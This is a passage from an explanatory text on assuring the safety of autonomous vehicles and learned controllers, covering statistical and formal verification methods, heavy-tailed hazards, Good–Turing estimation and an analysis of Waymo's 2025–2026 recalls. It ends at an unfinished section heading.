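If the tester could state how far the simulator is from reality as a single number, a simple formula would limit the real failure rate. The tester runs the same software with the same oracle in both worlds, and each world has its own probability distribution over possible runs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Since "the car hits the pedestrian" is one such event,

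|real failure probability − simulated failure probability| ≤ total variation distance

The car in the crossing example fails in 1 of every 10 million simulated encounters. If the distance is 0.01, this guarantees only that the real failure probability is below about 1%, or 100,000 times the simulated rate. The distance alone can't give a better guarantee. For example, a simulator might be perfect except that it leaves out low sun, which blinds the camera in 1% of real encounters. The distance is then 0.01, and the real failure probability could be as low as the simulated one if the car copes with low sun, or as high as about 1% if it fails whenever the sun is low.

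A useful guarantee would need a distance between the simulator and reality of about 1 in 10 million. A simulator could be perfect except for one situation that occurs in 1 of every 10 million encounters. By the rule of three, ruling out such a situation with 95% confidence takes 30 million real encounters, as many as testing the car directly would take.

A stronger bound limits the ratio between the two distributions instead of the difference. If no kind of run is more than K times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

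real failure probability ≤ K × simulated failure probability

With K equal to 10, a simulated rate of 1 in 10 million guarantees a real rate of at most 1 in a million. The ratio resembles the weights in importance sampling, where the tester chose the sampling distribution and assumed the other was known. But here the real distribution is unknown, and the limit has to hold for every kind of run, including those no one has recorded. A single situation that occurs on the road but never in the simulator, such as the low sun, makes K infinite.

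The tester can set such situations aside by adding their total real probability, r, to the bound:

real failure probability ≤ K × simulated failure probability + r

If situations that the simulator can't reproduce make up 1 in 10,000 real encounters, the bound is slightly above 1 in 10,000 however low the simulated rate is. To lower it, engineers have to model more of those situations or show separately that the car handles them, since running more simulations does not help.

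### Models that predict a range

Engineers can also allow for the gap by making the model predict a range of behaviour wide enough to include what the real system does. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every moment, the set of outputs it predicts contains every output the real system could produce. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) explain that if a conformant model's set contains no unsafe outputs, the real system cannot produce one either.

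If 99 measured stops from 40 km/h have distances between 8.6 and 9.7 metres, an ordinary model might predict 9.0 metres, whereas a conformant one predicts the whole range. If the pedestrian is 12 metres away, every stop in that range ends before the car reaches her. Among the models whose predictions contain all the measurements, engineers choose the one with the narrowest range, because a model that predicts anything from 1 to 100 metres can't be used to prove a stop safe.

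Engineers can check that the range contains the real result only for the stops they have measured, so the guarantee is statistical. After 99 measured stops, the next one under the same conditions has a 1 in 100 chance of being the longest so far, and could then lie outside the range. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10 million by measurement alone would take about 10 million stops.

Lützow and colleagues show that conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, so they can measure each part separately and combine the models. For a machine with five parts that each come in four variants, they need to analyse 20 part variants instead of 1,024 complete systems. On a test bench for car brakes, Lützow and colleagues modelled a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. After a design change, engineers can widen the range immediately and narrow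 it again when they have new measurements.

A bounded error range suits a brake better than a pedestrian detector. The detector's position error might stay within half a metre in every frame where it finds the pedestrian, but when it misses her, there is no position error to bound. A conformant model would have to include missed detections among its possible outputs, and the safety proof would then fail unless another part of the car compensates.

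### How regulators judge a simulator

The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show that their tools are credible. The assessment covers five properties of the simulation:

- its capability, meaning what it can do and the risks of relying on it
- its accuracy in reproducing measured data
- the correctness of its data and algorithms
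- its usability, including the training and experience that its users need
- its fitness for purpose within the operating domain

Manufacturers have to check that the code solves its equations correctly and, as a separate step, that the results match physical tests.

This assessment covers much more than a single distance between two distributions, and it is more achievable. It can reveal that a friction value is wrong for wet roads, or that a team is using a highway model in a city. But it can compare the simulator with only a small number of physical tests. If 50 track tests all match their simulated versions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 6% of encounters like those on the track.

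## Proving safety over a whole region from finitely many simulations

A finite number of simulations can prove that the simulated car is safe throughout a region of test conditions if the tester knows a limit on how fast the outcome can change between tested points.

### How one run covers its neighbours

The earlier requirement was that the car stay more than 2 metres from the pedestrian. We call a run's robustness value its margin. Suppose that changing the car's speed by 1 km/h never changes the margin by more than 0.3 metres. A run at 35 km/h with a margin of 1.6 metres then rules out a violation at every speed from 30 to 40 km/h, because a change of 5 km/h can reduce the margin by at most 1.5 metres. A second run at 45 km/h with the same margin covers 40 to 50 km/h, so the two runs together cover the infinitely many speeds between 30 and 50 km/h.

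The general rule uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most the margin can change per unit change in the parameter. If a run's margin is larger than L × r, every case within distance r of that run is safe. Where the margin is too small, the tester divides the neighbourhood and runs more simulations.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the space is divided into boxes with sides of 0.1, six parameters give a million boxes and 20 give 10²⁰. With one 10-second run per box, a single processor would need 116 days for six parameters and 32 trillion years for 20. A run at the centre of a box must also cover the corners, which are 0.12 away with six parameters and 0.22 away with 20, so each run needs nearly twice the margin with 20 parameters.

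The tester also has to know L, and test runs can only give a lower bound on it. In the earlier example of a detector in fading light, the margin was 1.0 metre at 20, 10 and 5 lux. A tester who estimated L from those three runs would get zero and conclude that the car is safe in any light, but at 4 lux it hit the pedestrian. No finite L exists in this example because the detector's decision switches at a threshold, which makes the margin jump.

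For a network without such a switch, engineers can calculate a valid L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The result is usually far too high, because the layers rarely all reach their maximum stretch on the same pair of inputs. For example, ten layers that can each stretch a difference threefold give an L of 59,049.

### Tubes around simulated runs

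When engineers have equations for a machine, they can instead limit how far apart two runs drift. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, call such a limit a discrepancy function. It gives the greatest possible distance between two runs at any time, based on their starting states, and shrinks to zero as the starting states come together. Their tool, C2E2, uses it as follows:

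1. Cover the set of starting states with small balls.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball, using a solver that returns regions certain to contain the true path, even between time steps.
3. Widen the path by the discrepancy function, which gives a tube containing every run that starts in the ball.
4. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, remove the ball from the list. If part of the simulated path, after widening, lies wholly inside the unsafe states, report a failure. Otherwise, halve the radius and repeat.

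If the tool reports that the system is safe, no run from the starting set can reach an unsafe state within the time limit. But if the runs of a safe system come arbitrarily close to an unsafe state, the tool can keep halving the balls forever, so C2E2 stops without a verdict once they reach a size of 10⁻⁷.

The number of simulations needed depends on how tight the discrepancy function is. The simplest one multiplies the starting distance by e^(Lt), where L now limits how much the system's rate of change differs between neighbouring states. In one damped electrical circuit with an L of 2.92, runs converge, but this function allows two runs that start 0.1 apart to be 3.3 apart after 1.2 time units. Duggirala and colleagues needed 70 simulations to prove a property of this circuit with the simple function, and 10 with either of two tighter ones.

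Their largest standard benchmark, a tracking controller with six state variables, took 84 simulations and 3.7 seconds for a horizon of 10 time units. At first, users had to supply the discrepancy function, but C2E2 has calculated it automatically since version 0.3, according to the tool's University of Illinois page. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues used automatically calculated bounds for what they believe was the first verification of a benchmark engine controller.

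Many car models mix code, equations and lookup tables, so engineers cannot derive a discrepancy function from them. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) estimates one from simulations instead. The method assumes that the distance between two runs is at most the starting distance times Ke^(γt), and fits K and γ to pairs of simulated runs. When fitted to more than 10 runs, the bound held at 96% of the points in 1,000 new runs, and with more than 20 it held at over 99.9%.

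On a laptop, DryVR took 208 seconds to report that an overtaking manoeuvre was safe over 50 time units for a range of starting positions. When the car ahead started closer, it found a violation in 153 seconds. The "safe" result is valid only if the fitted bound is correct everywhere. The remaining 0.1% of points could include the ones where the cars come too close, so the result is strong evidence of safety but not a proof.

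Both tools cover a limited time, but Fan and colleagues also give a condition under which safety during one sequence of manoeuvres extends to any number of repetitions. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that barrier certificates may also give guarantees over an infinite time. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to rise through zero as the system moves. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a related kind of logical proof to rule out collisions in a single-lane highway model for trips of any length. That guarantee applies to a trained network only if engineers also show that the network always obeys the limits on braking and acceleration that the proof assumes.

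### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

Software can prove a property of a neural network by passing a whole set of inputs through it at once. The simplest method records a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 to 22 metres away, one neuron outputs this distance, and another outputs the distance minus 5. A third neuron subtracts the second output from the first, so its output is always 5. Software that tracks only the limits subtracts a number between 15 and 17 from a number between 20 and 22, and computes an output between 3 and 7. This range contains the true value, so a proof based on it is valid, but the range is wider than necessary. Better tools also record how the neurons' outputs depend on each other.

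An exact answer is possible for networks whose neurons output zero below a threshold. Once it is known which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of them by treating a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary.

Reluplex was applied to ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's developers had compressed a large table of advisories into 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. One property requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours total. Another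 property took roughly 50 hours for a single network, and a third property was false. Tran and Xiang note that later researchers adopted these networks as a benchmark, and newer tools settle most of the properties in seconds.

These proofs apply to infinitely many encounters, but only to the network's advice at a single moment, so they don't establish that the aircraft stay apart as they move and the advice changes. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that verified models give practical assurance only if engineers connect the proven property to a requirement on the whole system.

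### Proofs with the network in the loop

To cover the whole control loop, the software starts with a set of states and calculates every command the network could give in those states. It then uses the equations of motion to find every state the machine could reach by the next decision. It repeats both steps until the time limit and checks each set for unsafe states.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 problems of this kind. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof for seven of the controllers. "No proof" includes cases where a team reported no result.

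| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
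| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The sets of starting states are often small. In the cruise-control problem, the car's starting speed varies only between 30 and 30.2 m/s. For the drone, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could complete a proof only for a set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

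A controller may be safe even if the proof fails. In simulation, the docking spacecraft seems stable, but the set that CORA calculates grows until it is useless. Each step adds unnecessary width, which the next step carries forward. If each decision makes the set 5% wider than it should be, the set is 11 times too wide after 50 decisions and 39 billion times too wide after 500. The drone's controller makes 50 decisions in 5 seconds, while the one balancing the pole makes 500 in 10 seconds. CORA completed its proof for the pole only with a starting set reduced to 40% of its original width in each of the four variables, or 2.6% of its original volume.

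The training method can make a network much easier to verify. The first robot controller was trained on single states and the second on sets of nearby states, which cut CORA's verification time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. But no network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, and the list of solved problems hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still counts scalability among the main open problems.

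The competition also includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop version of ACAS X that models the aircraft's motion. Nine networks give climb or descent advice once a second, and the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the first ten seconds. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the tests use four rates of descent. If the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration of the permitted range, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the requirement for the two slower descents and find violations for the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent passes.

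The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left at the end of the ten seconds, so a violation is not a near mid-air collision. How much a proof or a counterexample means depends on the requirement that engineers wrote down.

Such a proof also applies only to the model. Three tools proved that one pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network breaks the requirement. If the equations differ from the real machine, the proof may not hold for that machine, just as a simulated test result may not.

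### When the input is a camera image

A one-megapixel colour image has 3 million input values, so nobody can cover the possible images with boxes. Nobody has an equation that gives the image for each position of the car, either. In 2020, Tran and Xiang wrote that verification tools could not handle control systems with perception components.

Tools can check an image network on its own if the set of images is small enough. In the Metaroom problem from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), tools must determine whether a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved many such cases in 7 to 10 seconds each. Each proof covers small movements around one view of one scene.

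In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues extended closed-loop verification to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a generative network to produce the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and a few other numbers that control the rest of the image. They then fed the generator's output into the steering network. The combined network takes only these few numbers as input, so existing tools could analyse it together with the aircraft's motion. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

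The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a shadow across the centre line, the proof does not apply to an aircraft that meets one. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator captured. But their images came from a flight simulator and had only 128 grey pixels each, so the result is far from a proof about a real camera. A street varies far more than a runway, so a generator for the crossing example would need many more inputs, and the number of boxes would again become a problem.

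### Guarantees with a probability attached

Two statistical methods avoid the boxes because they don't have to show that failure is impossible. Their results are claims about the failure rate, although papers often present them as guarantees.

The scenario approach, which Marco Campi and colleagues developed, applies when engineers choose a design or a bound to fit randomly drawn runs. Suppose they fit one number, a limit on stopping distance, by simulating N random stops and taking the longest. If N is at least 3.0/ε, they can be 95% confident that at most a fraction ε of future stops will exceed the limit. For a broad class of problems, fitting two numbers requires 4.7/ε runs and fitting three requires 6.3/ε. These are the same figures as for allowing zero, one or two deaths in a road test, so each additional fitted number raises the requirement as much as allowing one more failure.

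The number of runs, N, does not depend on how many conditions vary. For ε = 0.001 and one fitted number, 3,000 runs are enough whether an encounter has 6 conditions or 20. The covering method needs a million boxes for 6 conditions and 10²⁰ for 20. The tradeoff is that up to one future stop in a thousand may exceed the limit.

The 95% refers to the draw of the N runs, since an unlucky draw can miss the long stops. The fraction ε refers to the next run, which must come from the same distribution as the others. The formula also shows a weakness in DryVR's statistical guarantee. Fan and colleagues fit two numbers, K and γ, but they require only 3.0/ε data points at 95% confidence because they prove the guarantee as if they had chosen the fitted curve before drawing the data.

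Conformal prediction bounds the error of a learned component without assuming anything about how the component works. Suppose engineers record 99 encounters, note the detector's largest position error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. If the next encounter comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked by size, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. In general, for n encounters and an allowed error rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

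The method can handle a missed pedestrian by counting the position error as infinite. The bound stays finite if this happens in no more than four of the 99 encounters. Engineers can then try to prove that the car never hits the pedestrian while the error stays within the bound. If they succeed, and the model of the car is correct, the car has at most a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian in the next encounter. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such bounds in the written specification of what perception passes to planning.

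Engineers have to apply the bound to whole encounters, as in this example, because a bound that holds for 95% of single frames would fail, on average, in five frames of a 100-frame encounter.

The 95% is an average over both the recorded encounters and the next one. The 99 recorded encounters fix the bound, and the share of future encounters that stay within it may be higher or lower than 95%. In nine out of ten such campaigns, that share would be between about 91% and 98%. The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the bound could fail in every one of them and still hold in 95% of encounters overall.

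As with the measured braking distances, an allowed error rate of 1 in 10 million requires about 10 million recordings. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so the only valid bound is infinite.

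## Conditions that first appear in service

A proof covers the region that engineers described, and a statistical bound covers encounters like the ones they recorded. A fleet in service meets some hazards that neither covers. Companies usually fix each of these after it turns up. How well this works depends on whether the danger comes from a few common kinds of situation or from a great many rare ones.

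### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a large share of all events.

Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the effect on testing. In both, the car meets on average one hazard it can't handle every 100,000 miles. The first has 10 kinds of hazard that each occur once per million miles, and the second has 10,000 kinds that each occur once per billion miles. In each world, engineers drive 10 million test miles and permanently fix every kind of hazard the first time they see it.

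Suppose a car meets a hazard every 100,000 miles on average, and engineers test it for 10 million miles, fixing each kind of hazard when they first meet it. If there are 10 equally common kinds, each would come up 10 times on average over that distance, so the chance of never seeing a given kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. On average, the engineers find the last kind after 2.9 million miles and meet no more hazards in the other 7 million. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, each has only a 1% chance of appearing during the test. The engineers fix about 100 kinds and leave 9,900, so the car still meets a hazard about every 101,000 miles.

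The next table adds a third world, where half the danger comes from 5 common kinds and half from 5,000 rare ones. It shows how much of the original hazard rate is left:

| Test miles | 10 common kinds | Half common, half rare | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 million | practically none | 45% | 90% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 18% | 37% |

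The mixed world is the most likely to mislead engineers. The hazard rate falls by almost half in the first 3 million miles. By 10 million miles, the engineers have dealt with the common hazards, and the next 90 million miles lower the rate only from 50% to 45% of its starting value. Extrapolating from the first 3 million miles would predict a reduction of nearly 90% by 10 million.

If p is the rate of each kind of hazard per mile, the rate left after n miles is on average

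remaining hazard rate = sum of p × e^(−pn) over all kinds

A single kind of hazard adds at most about 0.37/n to this sum, which happens when p is 1/n. Engineers have probably already found any kind much more common than that, and a much rarer kind adds little. Ten kinds therefore leave at most one hazard per 2.7 million miles after 10 million test miles, whatever their individual rates. With 10,000 kinds, the same calculation gives no useful limit. Nobody knows how many kinds exist on real roads, so the distance driven while fixing faults can't show how much danger is left. Engineers can still get a limit from the rule of three if they drive the repaired software for a new set of miles without a failure. That limit depends only on the total rate, so it is the same however the rate is divided among kinds.

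The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of hazard. Retraining a network on a truck with an unusual load might enable it to handle a thousand other loads that nobody has recorded, so the second world would improve much faster. But a fix can remove only part of a hazard or create a new one. If each fix removes 80% of the danger from one kind of hazard, a fifth of the danger in the first world remains after engineers have fixed all 10 kinds once.

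### Estimating how often something new will appear

Engineers can estimate from their own records how often they will meet a new kind of situation. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

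We can see why it works by removing one observation from the log at random. That observation would be new to someone who had seen just the others only if its kind appeared exactly once in the full log.

Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 unusual situations in a million miles, such as a mattress on the road or a pedestrian dressed as a traffic cone. Engineers sort these into 400 kinds, of which 120 occur once and 60 occur twice. The next unusual situation has an estimated 6% chance (120/2,000) of being a new kind, with a random error of about 1.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The fleet logs an unusual situation every 500 miles on average, so it can expect a new kind about every 8,300 miles.

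Engineers can also use the estimate to tell the first two worlds apart. A log of 10 million miles contains about 100 hazards in either world. In the first, 10 kinds appear about 10 times each, and probably none appears only once. In the second, about 99 kinds appear once, which gives an estimate of one new kind per 101,000 miles, the true figure. This works only if engineers keep logging a hazard after they have fixed it. Otherwise it stays in the log as a kind seen once and makes the estimate too high.

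The estimate also depends on how engineers divide situations into kinds. If they describe each situation in enough detail, no two are alike and the estimate is 100%, but if they use only three broad categories, it soon falls to zero. The estimate measures how often new kinds appear, not how dangerous they are. Most new kinds will be harmless to a car that brakes for anything it doesn't recognise.

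Something new can still happen when the estimate is zero. A more cautious method is to list the kinds seen in the first half of the 10 million miles and check whether any others appear in the second half. If none do, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that all the unlisted kinds together occur at a rate below 3 per 5 million miles. This limit and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so neither applies when it first drives in winter or on a freeway.

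Looking far ahead is harder. Good and George Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to predict how many new kinds will appear during further driving. Let t be the new distance divided by the distance already driven, and N₁, N₂ and so on the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on. Then

expected new kinds = tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − t⁴N₄ + …

If the log above also has 35 kinds seen three times and 24 seen four times, another half-million miles should add 60 − 15 + 4.4 − 1.5, or about 48 new kinds. For another 3 million miles, the terms are 360, −540, 945 and −1,944, which grow too quickly for their sum to be a useful estimate. In 2016, Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu showed that reducing the weight of the later terms extends the range of the prediction. They also proved that the range of any such method grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so a million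 miles of data is too little to predict how many new kinds a fleet will meet in a billion miles.

### Waymo's recalls

The most detailed public record of what a driverless fleet meets in service comes from the recall reports that Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they drive. Five recalls from the year to November 2026 concern the car's response to a particular situation on the road:

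| Recall | Situation | Dates of the events cited | Filed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | stopped school bus | 22 September to 14 November 2025 | December 2025 | 3,067 |
| 26E026 | flooded road | 20 April 2026 | May 2026 | 3,791 |
| 26E035 | freeway construction | 11 April to 18 May 2026 | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| 26E086 | closed freeway lane | 1 October to 9 November 2026 | November 2026 | 4,488 |
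| 26E087 | police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | November 2026 | 4,488 |

NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) documents an earlier recall, from May 2025, and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the June 2026 recall was the company's sixth.

The reports don't describe the tests Waymo ran before these events. School buses and roadworks are common on American roads, so Waymo may well have tested the cars with both.

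### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm.

Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involves an existing rule and a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. The rule was that the car should avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour. Waymo introduced the new prediction method in a release dated 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

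Getting out of the way of a bus is usually right, and the new predictions may have been better on average than the old ones. The fault appeared only when the car applied the old rule to the new predictions beside a stopped school bus. A list of road conditions would not have included this combination, because the rule and the predictions were both inside the software.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymos passing its stopped school buses. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of a similar case in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while looking into a rise in such events. The company validated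 a fix and installed it on all the cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on the 2 million miles a week that NPR reports.

The fix did not end the incidents. The school district reported five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district as counting Waymo's 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car was updated. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had found, so at least eight of the 20 had another cause, possibly a fault that it had not traced.

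The NTSB described a case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the company's remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, some of them driven by people. To an onlooker, this failure looked the same as the one in September, but no change to the prediction method would have prevented it.

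On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has worked. Its stated reason was that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because schools were open for about three months of the period before that date and about nine months after it. At an unchanged rate, three-quarters of the incidents would have happened after the fix, or more as the fleet grew. A small majority could mean that the rate had fallen. NHTSA has not published the counts needed to tell whether it did, and the query is partly meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

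Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. There may be more violations than citations, because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car for it to be cited.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car would have passed a test of its perception system, because the error was in its decision to keep going. Waymo found that its cars might do the same on other fast roads.

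Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. This makes cars encounter deep water less often but doesn't change how they behave in it, and it relies on someone predicting where the water will be. The first restrictions were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA accepted the first restrictions only as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

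### Freeway construction and closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025, as CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reported. Its cars later entered closed sections of freeway in several ways.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

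Waymo stopped freeway trips again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The incidents returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. He had never heard of traffic breaks before he moved to California, but when he first encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind it.

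California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways in the state on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active work zones, even after corrections that followed incidents in May. The ban applies until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states.

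On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had no software fix ready, so its interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

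This record shows why kinds of situation are hard to count. A closed ramp, a gap between cones and a rolling police block could be three kinds or one. If they are all one kind, "closed freeway", then Waymo had seen it by April, and neither the April restrictions nor the June software fixed it. If they are three, the fixes may have worked on the first two, and the third had not yet appeared. But three cars drove into a construction closure in November, so at least one known hazard had returned in some form.

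The incidents were also clustered, and the 13 in the June recall happened on only three days. All the cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the cars behind it often will too. Good–Turing estimation assumes independent observations, so it counts a closure that seven cars entered on one day as a kind seen seven times, although the fleet may have come across it only once. Clustering therefore makes the estimate of how often new kinds will appear too low.

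### Police hand signals

Waymo's other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and the Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

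The car interpreted the officer's signal correctly, and moving into an intersection that looks clear is usually correct when nobody has told the driver to wait. It failed because it lost the instruction once it could no longer see the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe lost the pedestrian's earlier positions. A test that combines fixed conditions, such as an officer and heavy traffic, can miss this kind of fault unless the officer also disappears from view at the wrong moment.

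Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo told NHTSA that neither the school-bus fault nor the closed-lane incidents had caused any collisions. It also claims that its overall record is safer than that of human drivers, and NPR noted that two outside analyses supported this claim. Axios reported that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

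The recalls don't contradict that record, since a low crash rate is compatible with repeated mistakes that are rare or usually harmless. But a lack of collisions is weak evidence that a mistake is safe. If 11 cars enter closed lanes and none hits anything, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 24% of such entries end in a collision, and clustering makes even that limit too low. Even if one entry in 20 killed a road worker, a sample of 11 would probably include no collisions.

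NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone during drop-off. It is harder to write a test oracle for that question than for whether a stop arm was out.

Hogan expects engineers to work through such situations as they come up, recall by recall. This is the strategy followed in both invented worlds, and it succeeds quickly only where hazards are few and fixes are complete. Outsiders can't tell from Waymo's recalls which world its cars drive in, because the recalls include only problems serious enough to report. To estimate the tail, they would need the full log of unusual situations, including those the cars handled well.

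### A second operator and an airliner

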